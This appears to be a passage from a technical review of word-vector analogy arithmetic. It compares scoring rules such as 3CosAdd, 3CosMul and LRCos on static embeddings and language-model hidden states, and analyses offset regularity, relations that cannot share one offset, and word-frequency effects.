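| 3CosMul (product) | sparse | 56.83% | 68.24% |
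| Direction only | dense | 9.26% | 14.51% |
| Direction only | sparse | 0.66% | 0.75% |

Switching from the additive rule to the product rule adds four or five points for the dense vectors and more than 20 for the sparse ones. The dense vectors, which come from neural training, do much better under the additive rule, but the two are about level under the product rule. Levy and Goldberg conclude that the regularities are already present in the counts of which words occur together, and that skip-gram training preserves them rather than creating them.

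Later results for dense vectors vary more. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) reports that 3CosMul consistently outperformed 3CosAdd, but Linzen found only a small gain.

Even with the product, one similarity can still swamp the rest. Using 3CosMul on the dense vectors, Levy and Goldberg got *Fresno* as a wrong answer 82 times in questions about American cities and their states. Wrong answers that recurred at least ten times within a relation made up 39% of all errors with dense vectors and 49% with sparse ones.

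### Why direction alone fails

The direction-only rule in the table picks the word x with the highest cos(x − b, a* − a), which is the word whose offset from b is most nearly parallel to the example offset. This makes it the closest of the three rules to the parallelogram, but it is by far the worst at finding answers in a full vocabulary of nearly 190,000 words.

The rule ignores how far x is from b, so for *man : woman :: king : ?*, Levy and Goldberg expect it to find feminine words that may have nothing to do with royalty. The additive rule's cos(x, b) term keeps the search among words related to *king*.

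Direction is useful when the candidates have already been narrowed down. In a 2012 SemEval task, programs ranked supplied word pairs, such as *wife* and *ring*, by how well they fitted a relation. With dense vectors, the direction-only rule scored 44.77% on this task, against 38.49% for 3CosAdd. So the direction of an offset carries information about the relation, but far too little to pick one word out of a whole vocabulary.

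### Learning the relation from many pairs

All these rules take the relation from a single word pair, so they also pick up whatever else is peculiar to that pair. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, point out that *Queen* is also a rock band, so the offset from *king* to *queen* includes some music as well as gender. They tested two rules that use many pairs.

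3CosAvg averages the offsets of n example pairs and adds the result to b:

answer = the x with the highest cos(x, b + m), where m = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ* − aᵢ)

Drozd and colleagues believed that nobody had tried this, although Mikolov and colleagues had averaged ten pairs in 2013.

LRCos does without an offset. It turns "what is to France as Tokyo is to Japan?" into "which word belongs to the same class as *Tokyo* and is closest to *France*?" To recognise the class, Drozd and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each word a probability of belonging. The known capitals served as positive examples, and the countries plus an equal number of random words as negative ones. The score of a candidate is

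P(x belongs to the target class) × cos(x, b)

For BATS, which has 50 pairs per relation, they held out two pairs at a time and learned the rule from the other 48:

| Vectors | Rule | Inflection | Word formation | Facts | Word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 3CosAdd | 61.0% | 11.2% | 26.5% | 9.1% |
| Skip-gram | 3CosAvg | 69.8% | 15.2% | 34.6% | 9.6% |
| Skip-gram | LRCos | 87.2% | 45.6% | 43.6% | 15.4% |
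| GloVe | 3CosAdd | 59.9% | 10.2% | 31.5% | 10.9% |
| GloVe | 3CosAvg | 68.8% | 11.2% | 44.8% | 13.0% |
| GloVe | LRCos | 74.6% | 17.0% | 40.6% | 16.8% |

LRCos produces its largest gain, 34 points, on word formation with skip-gram. Words ending in *-ness* form a fairly coherent class, which a classifier can learn to recognise. LRCos helps much less with synonyms, because the answers include nouns, verbs and adjectives with nothing in common. Its typical mistake is also different. Given *ask : asks :: happen : ?*, it returned *realizes*, which has the right ending but is the wrong verb.

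The choice of rule can change which vectors score best. On the Google test set, GloVe beat a set of compressed count vectors by 79.6% to 58.1% under 3CosAdd, but under LRCos the count vectors scored slightly higher, 74.6% to 73.7%. Drozd and colleagues infer that a low 3CosAdd score shows only that this rule fails to recover the relation, not that the vectors lack it. That is right, but a high LRCos score is equally poor evidence that the vectors form parallelograms, because a classifier can succeed without a constant offset. Drozd and colleagues also concede that a learned rule may be too good at ignoring noise to make a fair benchmark.

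Even the success of 3CosAvg says less about parallelograms than it seems to. The average offset can be rearranged as

m = (average of the aᵢ*) − (average of the aᵢ)

The average offset *m* is the difference between the centres of two groups of words. Shuffling the list so that *France* is paired with *Tokyo* and *Japan* with *Paris* would not change it. Averaging can therefore find the general direction from countries to capitals even if the offsets for individual pairs point in different directions.

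Averaging shouldn't help much on the honest test either. Word2vec's inflections usually fail that test because their offsets have an average cosine of about 0.30, and passing requires 0.5. For offsets of equal length, the dot product of the mean offset m with one of them is the average of the individual dot products, so the shortfall remains. Averaging does cancel the peculiarities of single pairs, which otherwise pull the sum towards unrelated words. It also makes the step shorter, because the parts that disagree cancel out. With 48 such offsets, m is about 0.56 times as long as one of them.

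### The same rules on language-model vectors

Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, tested all of these rules on BATS with vectors from 13 models. They fed each model each word on its own and took the hidden state after the last layer, averaging across tokens if the model split the word into several. The candidate answers were about 80,000 words from the dictionary database WordNet (fewer for word2vec and GloVe, whose vocabularies lack some of them), excluding the three input words.

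The table gives their overall scores for seven of the models. The first column of scores is for a baseline that returns the nearest neighbour of b without using an offset. The baseline scores are averaged here over the four groups of relations.

| Vectors | Nearest to b | 3CosAdd | 3CosMul | 3CosAvg | LRCos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | 8.20% | 14.49% | 14.54% | 20.00% | 13.10% |
| LLaMA3 | 6.15% | 4.96% | 4.80% | 5.90% | 5.30% |
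| Mistral | 6.15% | 4.94% | 4.76% | 6.20% | 6.35% |
| OLMo | 6.55% | 5.25% | 4.99% | 6.45% | 6.65% |
| OpenELM | 3.50% | 1.65% | 1.41% | 3.50% | 1.35% |
| ADA-002 | 13.45% | 41.23% | 42.38% | 44.65% | 37.50% |
| word2vec | 18.10% | 32.29% | 30.96% | 38.55% | 46.05% |

The first five models generate text. ADA-002 is an OpenAI embedding model, so its high score doesn't mean that a text generator's hidden states behave the same way.

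The paper's description of the baseline is ambiguous, because its worked example looks up the neighbour of a* rather than b. But a given a* has the same neighbour in every question that uses it, so that neighbour could be the right answer for only about one of the 49 other pairs in a typical inflection relation. Word2vec's baseline score of 39% on inflections is therefore possible only if the program looks up the neighbour of b.

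For the five text generators, multiplying gives no useful gain. LLaMA2 rises by 0.05 points and the other four fall slightly. A likely reason is that their cosines are all rather high. Mahajan and colleagues compared billions of word pairs and found that many language models give even unrelated words high similarities. Suppose that all the similarities lie close to some level s, so that each is s + d with d small. Then

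ln(s + d) ≈ ln s + d/s

and adding and subtracting three such logarithms ranks words in nearly the same order as adding and subtracting the similarities themselves. The shift to (c + 1)/2 spoiled the Baghdad example in the same way. High cosines can't be the whole story, though. Word2vec gives unrelated words low similarities, and 3CosMul still lowered its score here, by 1.3 points. It gained on inflections (77.5% to 80.4%) and lost on facts (13.7% to 9.2%) and word meaning (6.2% to 1.4%).

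Averaging the offsets raises the score of every model in the table. But for LLaMA3, Mistral, OLMo and OpenELM, 3CosAdd scores below the baseline that ignores the example pair, and averaging only brings the score back to roughly that baseline. The simplest explanation is that these models' offsets point in such different directions that their average is short, and adding it to b changes little. LLaMA2 is the exception. Its score rises from 8.20% with no offset to 14.49% with one and 20.00% with an average, so its offsets do carry information about the relations.

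LRCos, the best rule for word2vec, is not reliably the best for the text generators. On inflections it lowers LLaMA2's accuracy from 23.0% to 15.0%. If every word has a similar cosine with b, the second factor in the LRCos score hardly distinguishes the candidates, and the ranking depends mostly on the classifier. LRCos would then tend to pick words of the right class that are unrelated to the question. But on facts it raises LLaMA3's accuracy from 1.1% to 10.4% and Mistral's from 1.0% to 11.0%. Some of that gain may come from pairs that share an answer, because the classifier may have seen the right answer in training.

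These results come from one layer and one way of presenting words, and neither choice favours the arithmetic. The model predicts the next token from the last hidden state, so after *cat* that state should reflect what is likely to follow as well as the word itself. Isolated words are also ambiguous. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) reports that many relations in LLaMA2 scored lower without a fixed phrase before each word, though a few scored slightly higher, and that wrong answers were often input words. The low scores of LLaMA3 and Mistral are good evidence against using isolated last-layer vectors as word embeddings, but weak evidence about what the middle layers contain.

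Additive scoring is still used for hidden states. For instance, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) ranks candidates by their cosine with the summed vector.

### Why an added vector is read as a sum

A researcher who adds a vector to a running model doesn't choose a scoring rule, because the model's output step does the scoring, and does it additively. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, set out the algebra for the vectors that a model's feed-forward blocks add. The same algebra applies to a vector that a person adds.

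Let h be the final hidden state and e_w the row of the unembedding that belongs to token w. The model scores each token by the dot product e_w · h, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total:

P(w) = exp(e_w · h) / Σ exp(e_u · h), summed over all tokens u

If somebody adds a vector v to h, the numerator becomes

exp(e_w · (h + v)) = exp(e_w · h) × exp(e_w · v)

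Each token's probability is multiplied by exp(e_w · v), and then all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Now let v be an offset with a coefficient k, so that v = k(a* − a), where a and a* are hidden states for the two example words. The model ranks tokens by

e_w · h + k (e_w · a*) − k (e_w · a)

When k is 1 and h is the hidden state for b, this has the same form as Levy and Goldberg's expansion of 3CosAdd, with dot products in place of cosines. Because dot products depend on vector length, a long hidden state contributes more to the sum than a short one, and a token with a long unembedding vector gets more extreme scores.

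The exponentials make the formula look multiplicative, since the numerator for k = 1 can also be written

exp(e_w · h) × exp(e_w · a*) / exp(e_w · a)

This resembles 3CosMul, but it multiplies exponentials of the similarities rather than the similarities themselves. Exponentials preserve order, so words are still ranked by the sum, and one large term can still dominate it. For example, if the dot products for *Mosul* and *Iraq* were 20 times the dense similarities in the table, *Mosul* would lead by 20 × 0.090 = 1.8, and the model would give it exp(1.8) ≈ 6 times the probability of *Iraq*.

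3CosMul can't fix this because it doesn't produce a vector. It compares each candidate with three vectors and combines the results into a score, and no single vector v has a dot product with every candidate that equals that score. The score is zero for any candidate at right angles to b, so v would have to lie along b, and for the same reason it would have to lie along a*. Unless b and a* point in the same or opposite directions, only the zero vector satisfies both conditions. Using 3CosMul in a transformer would therefore mean replacing the output step rather than adding a vector to a hidden state.

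Of the other rules, 3CosAvg yields a vector, m, that researchers can add like any other. LRCos as a whole doesn't yield a vector, but researchers could add its classifier's weights, which form a vector pointing towards the target class.

A larger coefficient on the offset can partly reproduce the effect of the product rule. With the dense similarities for the Baghdad question, multiplying the offset from *London* to *England* by k gives *Mosul* a score of 0.755 − 0.011k and *Iraq* a score of 0.631 + 0.023k, so *Iraq* overtakes *Mosul* once k exceeds about 3.6. But a larger coefficient also raises the score of every other word that is more similar to *England* than to *London*, even if it is unrelated to Baghdad, so a third word may overtake both.

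The algebra leaves out the normalisation that many transformers, including GPT-2, apply to the final hidden state before the unembedding. GPT-2 subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds another. The divisor is the same for every token, so the contributions of h and v still add up within each score, but it depends on h + v. Adding a long vector usually increases the divisor, which shrinks the contribution of h. With normalisation, the added vector also no longer multiplies each token's probability by exactly exp(e_w · v). Geva and colleagues omit the normalisation from their equations and report that their findings held when they put it back.

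The algebra also applies only to a vector added after the last layer. Activation addition usually adds v at an earlier layer, and after the remaining layers, the final scores may not be the sum of what h and v would have contributed separately.

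## Do word pairs in the same relation share an offset?

Offsets from the same relation are far from equal, but in word2vec the offsets of correctly matched pairs are more parallel than those of the same words wrongly matched. The difference is large for inflections, moderate for word formation, and small for facts and word meaning. Fournier and colleagues found this by comparing the offsets directly, without checking which word the arithmetic returns.

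### Accuracy falls as the answer gets further away

An analogy score can't settle the question, because it depends heavily on how close b* is to b. Rogers and colleagues sorted the BATS questions by the cosine between these two words and counted how often 3CosAdd found the right answer, with the input words excluded:

| Cosine between b and b* | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
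| 0.2 to 0.3 | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 17.3% | 6.3% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 56.2% | 57.8% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 85.5% | 83.5% |

Scores also differ by type of relation. GloVe answered 59.5% of the inflection questions correctly, but only 26.3% of those about facts, 10.2% of those about word meaning and 8.2% of those about word formation. Rogers and colleagues link these differences to the distance between the paired words' vectors. Two inflected forms of a word occur in similar contexts, whereas *happy* and *happiness* are different parts of speech, so their vectors are probably farther apart.

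LRCos doesn't use an offset, but its accuracy on GloVe also rose, from 1.8% for the most distant answers to 88.5% for the closest. The pattern therefore doesn't show that offsets only work over short distances. It may instead come from LRCos and 3CosAdd both ranking words near b higher. The table also pools 40 relations, and inflections probably make up most of its bottom rows, so some of the rise may come from inflections having more regular offsets.

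A small example gives more direct evidence that offsets vary. Rogers and colleagues used GloVe to complete *marry : ?* with ten different verbs and their *re-* forms as the example pairs. Only *apply : reapply* gave *remarry*. *Acquire : reacquire* gave *fiancée*, *tell : retell* gave *betrothed*, and six other pairs gave *marries* or *marrying*. The distance from *marry* to *remarry* was the same every time, so the different results must come from the example offsets. The margins were often narrow. With *invest : reinvest*, the cosine similarity to the vector computed by the analogy was 0.59 for *marries* and 0.57 for *remarry*.

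Their explanation is that a prefix with a fairly constant meaning may not have a constant effect on context. Verbs with *re-* might appear more often near words like *again*, but *retell* and *remarry* may not do so to the same degree.

### What the analogy score adds up

Fournier and colleagues split the score into parts to find out how much of it comes from the offsets. Let o_a and o_b again be the offsets a* − a and b* − b, with word vectors of length 1, so that only the dot product of b + o_a with each candidate matters. Since b* equals b + o_b, the product for the right answer expands to

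(b + o_a) · b* = b · b* + o_a · o_b + o_a · b

The term b · b* is the within-pair similarity, the cosine between the two words of the target pair. The term o_a · o_b is the offset similarity, which the test is supposed to measure. The last term, o_a · b, doesn't involve b*, so it can't favour one candidate over another.

In the earlier made-up example, *cat : cats :: dog : dogs*, the three terms are 0.70, 0.18 and 0, so within-pair similarity makes up about 80% of the total. In word2vec, the average within-pair similarity was also large compared with the other terms. The offset similarity was positive for all 40 BATS relations but almost always smaller than the within-pair similarity.

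So a program can pass the ordinary test with offsets that are hardly parallel, and it can fail with fairly parallel ones if b* is far from b. It remains unclear how parallel offsets should be to count as regular. A cosine of 0.30 is low compared with 1, but Fournier and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.000 for offsets between randomly chosen words.

### Right pairs and wrong pairs

Random words are too easy a comparison, as a made-up two-dimensional embedding shows. Let *France* be (0, 1), *China* (0, −1), *Paris* (4, 1) and *Beijing* (4, −1). The offsets from *France* to *Paris* and from *China* to *Beijing* are both (4, 0), so their cosine is 1.

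Pairing each country with the wrong capital gives offsets of (4, −2) from *France* to *Beijing* and (4, 2) from *China* to *Paris*. Their cosine is (16 − 4)/20 = 0.6. They are still fairly parallel because both include the same shift from countries to capitals.

Suppose instead that training had put both capitals at (4, 0), so that neither was closer to its own country. The offsets of the true pairs would be (4, −1) and (4, 1), with a cosine of 15/17, or 0.88. The wrong pairs would have the same two offsets and therefore the same cosine. Schluter described this problem, in which the true pairs look regular although nothing in the embedding connects *Paris* with *France*.

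Fournier and colleagues therefore use two measures. Offset concentration is the average cosine between the offsets of different pairs in a relation. For N pairs with offsets o₁ to o_N, it is

concentration = (1 / N(N − 1)) Σ cos(oᵢ, oⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

Pairing consistency compares the offsets of true pairs with those of shuffled pairs. A program keeps the first word of each pair, reassigns the second words at random without recreating any true pair, and computes the cosines between the new offsets. It repeats this 50 times. The score is the probability that a random cosine between true offsets is higher than a random cosine between shuffled offsets, averaged over the 50 shuffles. The score is 0.5 if matching the words correctly makes no difference, and 1 if every true cosine is higher than every shuffled one. The first made-up embedding scores 1 and the second scores 0.5.

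For example, suppose the true cosines are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the shuffled ones are 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The true cosine is higher in seven of the nine comparisons, so the score is 0.78. A BATS relation with 50 pairs has 1,225 true cosines and 1,225 shuffled ones. The score depends only on the order of the cosines, so a high score doesn't mean that the offsets are close to parallel.

These are the results for word2vec, averaged over the relations in each group:

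| Measure and pairs | Inflection | Word formation | Facts | Word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, true pairs | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |
| Concentration, true pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| Concentration, shuffled pairs | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| Concentration, mismatched classes from the same group | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
| Concentration, mismatched classes from different groups | 0.175 | 0.173 | 0.223 | 0.134 |
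| Concentration, random first words | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.069 |

In the mismatched rows, the second words come from a different relation. Singular nouns might be paired with past-tense verbs, for example. These pairs share no relation, yet in every group except inflection, the offsets in at least one mismatched set are closer to parallel than those of the true pairs. Fournier and colleagues suggest that mismatched classes lie further apart, which makes the offsets between them more alike. In the made-up example, widening the gap between countries and capitals from 4 to 10 would raise the cosine between the wrong pairs' offsets from 0.6 to 0.92.

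For inflections, shuffling removes more than 60% of the concentration, so correct pairing matters a great deal. For facts, it removes only about a seventh, and replacing the first words with random words gives a slightly higher concentration than the true pairs have. Most of the apparent regularity in relations such as countries and capitals therefore comes from the second words clustering tightly. These figures are averages over ten relations, and an individual relation may be above or below its group's average.

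The scores for word meaning are barely above chance, but a study of human judgment suggests that the parallelogram has some value there too. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate 4,048 completed analogies for how similar the relations in the two pairs were. People and six language models had supplied the completions for relations such as part and whole or cause and effect. Among the most frequent answers from each group, those that raters preferred tended to be rarer words and to fit the parallelogram in GloVe's space more closely. Some of that fit could come from choosing a word of the right class, since the study did not compare true pairs with shuffled ones. The study also measured only where the answers lie in GloVe, so it provides no evidence about the language models' hidden states.

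Averaging offsets can make them seem more regular than they are. Fournier and colleagues show that if each offset has length 1, the average cosine between the offsets and their own mean direction is

√(1/N + ((N − 1)/N) × concentration)

For word2vec's inflections, the formula gives a cosine of about 0.56 between an offset and the mean offset, though the average cosine between two individual offsets is only 0.295. Even if all the offsets were perpendicular to each other, the formula would give 0.14 for 50 offsets and 0.32 for ten, because each offset is part of the mean. A cosine of 0.3 with the mean of ten offsets is therefore no evidence of a shared direction.

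### The token tables of BERT and GPT-2

Fournier and colleagues also applied both measures to the token tables of BERT and GPT-2, an early test of vectors from transformers. The table below gives concentration first, then consistency. Numberbatch is a static embedding that combines text with a hand-built database of general knowledge.

| Vectors | Inflection | Word formation | Facts | Word meaning |
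|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.295 / 0.851 | 0.156 / 0.679 | 0.198 / 0.559 | 0.031 / 0.539 |
| GloVe | 0.345 / 0.860 | 0.237 / 0.710 | 0.255 / 0.623 | 0.004 / 0.550 |
| Numberbatch | 0.357 / 0.924 | 0.224 / 0.805 | 0.251 / 0.674 | 0.034 / 0.552 |
| BERT tokens | 0.217 / 0.821 | 0.178 / 0.632 | 0.151 / 0.569 | 0.016 / 0.517 |
| GPT-2 tokens | 0.097 / 0.651 | 0.270 / 0.732 | 0.071 / 0.513 | 0.011 / 0.508 |

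BERT's offsets for inflections are nearly as consistent as word2vec's. BERT scores fairly high on the ordinary analogy test, which excludes the input words as answers, and near zero on the "honest" test, which allows them. Neither score describes this consistency well. The offsets are much more parallel for true pairs than for shuffled ones, but their average cosine is only 0.217, so adding one pair's offset to b usually gives a vector that is still closer to b than to b*.

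GPT-2's table is much less consistent on inflections but better than word2vec's on word formation, where it also kept most of its accuracy on the honest test. Spelling may be one reason. Both transformers split rarer words into pieces, and if the vectors for *sadness* and *madness* both include a piece for *ness*, their offsets from *sad* and *mad* share a component unrelated to the contexts in which the words occur. Word2vec treats each word as a unit, so its offsets have no such component.

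Numberbatch is the clearest case of the ordinary test giving the wrong ranking. It has the highest pairing consistency in all four groups, but with the input words excluded it scores only 36.0% on inflection questions, about half of word2vec's score, and 6.0% on word-formation questions.

The token tables are good evidence that transformer training can produce regular offsets, but they don't show what happens to those offsets once hidden states depend on context.

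### Can a program learn the relation from the offset?

Offsets within a relation may vary and still be distinguishable from those of other relations. Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015), in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, tested this with 12,458 word pairs from 15 relations. They first clustered the offsets without using the relation labels. For word2vec, about 90% of the pairs like *accept : accepts* fell in a single cluster. Plurals and past tenses also clustered together, but offsets for relations of meaning were spread across many clusters.

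Some of the errors show that an offset contains more than the relation between the two words. *Study : studies* and *run : runs* were grouped apart from the other verb pairs because the same forms are also nouns. Part-whole pairs split by topic into separate clusters for weapons, dwellings and vehicles. Collective-noun pairs such as *army : ants* fell into a large mixed cluster of pairs whose second word was an animal. An offset cancels only what the two words have in common, so a topic that belongs mainly to one of them remains.

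Results were far better with labelled examples. Vylomova and colleagues trained a linear classifier to assign each offset to one of nine relations, and it achieved an F-score of 0.97, where 1 means no errors. The F-score combines the share of accepted pairs that are right with the share of right pairs that are accepted. This result is compatible with the weak consistency scores because the task is easier. Every test pair belonged to one of the nine relations, so the classifier never had to reject a mismatched pair such as *France : Beijing* and could often succeed by recognising the classes of the two words.

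When random word pairs were added to the test, a separate classifier for each relation had to accept or reject each pair. Some classifiers accepted pairs that did not have the relation. Only 13% of the pairs that the part-whole classifier accepted were correct, and the past-tense classifier accepted *turn : took*, which matches a verb with the past tense of a different verb.

Vylomova and colleagues then added reversed and shuffled pairs to the training data as examples to reject. For parts and wholes, precision (the share of accepted pairs that were right) rose from 13% to 95%, while recall (the share of true pairs that were accepted) fell from 96% to 84%. For verbs with *re-*, recall fell from 29% to 13%. That relation is hard partly because the two words' meanings diverge. For example, *union* mostly occurs in text about trade unions, and *reunion* in text about social gatherings.

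The improvement shows that offsets contain usable information about many relations, but not that each relation has one offset, because these later classifiers could draw curved boundaries around scattered groups. The test was also less strict than pairing consistency because it added random pairs rather than shuffled ones. And a classifier can memorise words, for instance by accepting any pair that begins with *animal*. When the training and test pairs shared no words, the classifiers trained with reversed and shuffled pairs remained precise but missed many more true pairs.

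### Relations that can't have one offset

For some relations, no amount of training text could produce a constant offset. The simplest are symmetric relations, which hold in both directions. If *hot* is the opposite of *cold*, then *cold* is the opposite of *hot*. Suppose that "opposite of" had a constant offset r. Then

cold − hot = r and hot − cold = r

Adding the two equations gives 0 = 2r, so r is zero and *hot* and *cold* have the same vector. Requiring the two offsets to be only approximately equal doesn't help, because they point in exactly opposite directions whatever the words' vectors are.

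The same problem arises in TransE, a 2013 system that stores databases of facts as vectors. TransE learns a vector r for each relation, so that adding r to the vector for *Paris* should give the vector for *France*. *RotatE* (Sun, Deng et al., 2019) points out that TransE must represent any symmetric relation by a zero vector, which pulls the related items together.

Listing each pair in a fixed order avoids the contradiction. "Counterpart of the opposite sex" is a symmetric relation, and *king* and *queen* can illustrate a non-zero offset only because the test lists the male word first. Antonymy as a whole has no such obvious order and can't have one offset, but a particular scale of opposites can have both, such as size, with small listed before large. Vylomova and colleagues, who left symmetric relations out of their own data, cite a 2013 study by Márton Makrai and colleagues that sorted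 antonyms into classes such as quality, time and distance. In about two-thirds of the classes, the offsets were significantly more alike than chance.

**Many-to-one relations** fail for a different reason. *Houston* and *Dallas* are both in Texas, so a constant offset from city to state would require

Houston + r = Texas = Dallas + r

and the two cities would have the same vector. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Knowledge Graph Embedding by Translating on Hyperplanes*, derive this for TransE, along with the mirror-image result for one-to-many relations. They also counted how common such relations are. Of the 1,345 relations in a subset of the fact database Freebase, only 24% were one-to-one.

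Here approximation does help. The two offsets differ by exactly the vector between the cities:

(Texas − Houston) − (Texas − Dallas) = Dallas − Houston

If the vectors for *Houston* and *Dallas* are close together compared with their distance from *Texas*, their offsets to *Texas* are nearly equal. The arithmetic can then find *Texas* from either city, because *Texas* only has to be the closest candidate. When the question goes from state to city, the small difference between the offsets determines whether the answer is *Houston* or *Dallas*. This fits the sharp drop in accuracy that Linzen found after reversing such questions.

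Wang and colleagues propose projecting the vectors onto a plane chosen for each relation before adding r. *Houston* and *Dallas* can then have the same projection even if their vectors differ in the direction perpendicular to the plane. *Interpreting Knowledge Graph Relation Representation from Word Embeddings* (2019) makes a similar distinction for word vectors. Word pairs share an offset when the relation is one-to-one, apart from synonyms, and the two words differ by a fixed set of contexts. In looser relations, the contexts that change can vary from pair to pair. In the extreme case, the pairs share only the part of the vectors that is the same for both words.

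Cyclic relations can't have a constant offset either. Dai (2020), in *Word2vec Conjecture and A Limitative Result*, starts from the days of the week. If "the day after" had the offset r, *Tuesday* would be *Monday* + r, *Wednesday* would be *Monday* + 2r, and so on. After seven steps the week returns to *Monday*:

Monday = Monday + 7r

So r is zero and all seven days have the same vector. The theorem covers every relation that returns to its starting point after a fixed number of steps greater than one, such as twelve for months or two for antonyms. It holds for any number of dimensions and any training method.

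Dai also observes that order doesn't matter when adding vectors but can matter when applying relations. If "mother of" and "father of" each had a constant offset, a person's mother's father and father's mother would have the same vector.

These proofs refute the idea that every relation could be a vector difference, which Dai is careful not to attribute to Mikolov and colleagues. They matter less in practice. For example, an embedding could place the days at equal intervals on a straight line from *Monday* to *Sunday*, with one long jump back. Six of the seven offsets would then be identical, and a test that left out *Sunday : Monday* would find a perfect regularity. The concentration over all seven offsets would still be 0.43, higher than word2vec's average for inflections.

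A circle can represent the whole week without a jump, with each day a turn of about 51 degrees from the one before. Dai suggests rotations for cyclic relations, and Sun and colleagues had already built RotatE on the same principle. In RotatE, a symmetric relation can be a half-turn, since a second half-turn leads back to the first word. Rotations still can't map several cities to the same state, because they never bring two different points together.

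On the circle, every step applies the same rotation R but has a different offset, because the offset from a starting word vector b is Rb − b, which changes with b. The seven offsets point in seven directions, so their average is zero and their concentration is −0.17. An embedding could therefore represent the relation perfectly and still seem irregular when measured by its offsets.

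## How much of an offset reflects word frequency?

Word vectors contain information about how common each word is, and subtracting a rare word's vector from a common word's vector leaves some of it in the offset. Experiments on static embeddings confirm that frequency affects offsets, but no one seems to have published a figure for how much of a typical analogy offset it accounts for. Hidden states in transformers also contain frequency information, but no one appears to have tested whether steering vectors do.

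### How frequency gets into a word vector

A simplified model of word prediction shows how this can happen. Suppose the probability of a word in some context is proportional to exp(c · w), where w is the word's vector and c is a vector summarising the context. Training can give a common word a high average probability across contexts by adjusting the length or the direction of its vector.

Length works even if contexts point equally in all directions, so that c · w is negative as often as it is positive. Exponentials gain more from a high score than they lose from an equally low one. For example, exp(1) + exp(−1) is about 3.1, but exp(2) + exp(−2) is about 7.5. A longer vector produces more extreme scores, and so a higher average probability. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, extend a model by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues and derive the relationship

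log p(w) ≈ |w|² / 2d − log Z

where p(w) is the word's overall frequency, d is the number of entries in its vector and Z is a constant.

Direction works if the contexts have something in common. Let m be the part that all context vectors share, so that c = m + c′. Then

exp(c · w) = exp(m · w) × exp(c′ · w)

The first factor is the same in every context, so moving a word's vector towards m makes the word more probable in all of them. The usual rescaling to length 1 removes the frequency information in a vector's length but keeps the frequency information in its direction.

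Word2vec and GloVe use different training formulas, so this model can't predict how strongly frequency affects their vectors. Mu and Viswanath looked for the effect in six sets of English vectors. In each set, the average vector over the whole vocabulary was far from zero, with a length between a sixth and a half of a typical word vector's. After subtracting that average, they used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the vectors vary most. A handful of the 300 directions accounted for much more of the variation than the rest. Their plot shows that a word's position along the top two depends on its frequency, but they give no correlation.

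Word frequency affects any search for the nearest word. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) warns that words of similar frequency lie closer together than their meanings justify. An analogy program may therefore pick a word partly because its frequency is close to the one implied by the sum b − a + a*.

### Removing the dominant directions

Mu and Viswanath propose deleting what the word vectors share. Their procedure subtracts the average vector μ from every word vector, then removes the vector's components along the top D directions u₁ to u_D. They used D = 3 for Google's word2vec vectors and D = 2 for GloVe, and tested both on the Google analogy questions:

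| Questions | word2vec, original | word2vec, processed | GloVe, original | GloVe, processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 72.28% | 73.36% | 79.22% | 79.25% |
| Syntactic | 73.46% | 73.50% | 74.95% | 75.40% |
| All | 72.93% | 73.44% | 76.89% | 77.15% |

The gains were tiny, and accuracy fell on some relations, such as turning adjectives into adverbs, where GloVe went from 40.42% to 39.21%. Overall accuracy fell by about a quarter of a percentage point with skip-gram vectors of 900 and 1,000 numbers trained for the paper. The same processing helped much more with judging how similar two sentences are, a task that involves no subtraction. The correlation between GloVe-based similarity scores and human ratings rose from 0.49 to 0.57.

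Mu and Viswanath suggest that analogies gain less because subtracting one word vector from another already cancels much of what the two share. To check this, write αᵢ(w) for a word's coefficient along the direction uᵢ. Each word vector is then

w = μ + α₁(w) u₁ + ... + α_D(w) u_D + the rest

In the offset a* − a, the average μ cancels if the program hasn't rescaled the vectors first. Each dominant direction uᵢ contributes (αᵢ(a*) − αᵢ(a)) uᵢ, which is zero only if the two words have the same coefficient. If that coefficient tracks frequency, this term cancels for two equally common words but not for a common word paired with a rare one.

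The small gains could mean that offsets contain little frequency information, or that they contain a good deal but it rarely changes which word ranks first. We can't tell which from analogy accuracy, particularly with the input words excluded, as they must have been for word2vec to score above 70%. Measuring how parallel the offsets are before and after the processing would be more informative.

### Changing how often one word appears

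A more direct test is to change a word's frequency and retrain the embedding. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) did this in *Double-Hard Debias* because they suspected that frequency distorts the gender direction, which Bolukbasi and colleagues had computed from ten pairs such as *she* and *he*. They trained GloVe on a billion-word corpus and recorded the offsets of the ten pairs. Then they duplicated every sentence containing *boy* and trained GloVe again.

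The length of the offset between *boy* and *girl* changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for *man* and *woman*. The angles between the *boy*–*girl* offset and the other nine offsets also changed more than the angles among those nine. Doubling the sentences that contain *daughter* had a similar effect on the offset between *daughter* and *son*.

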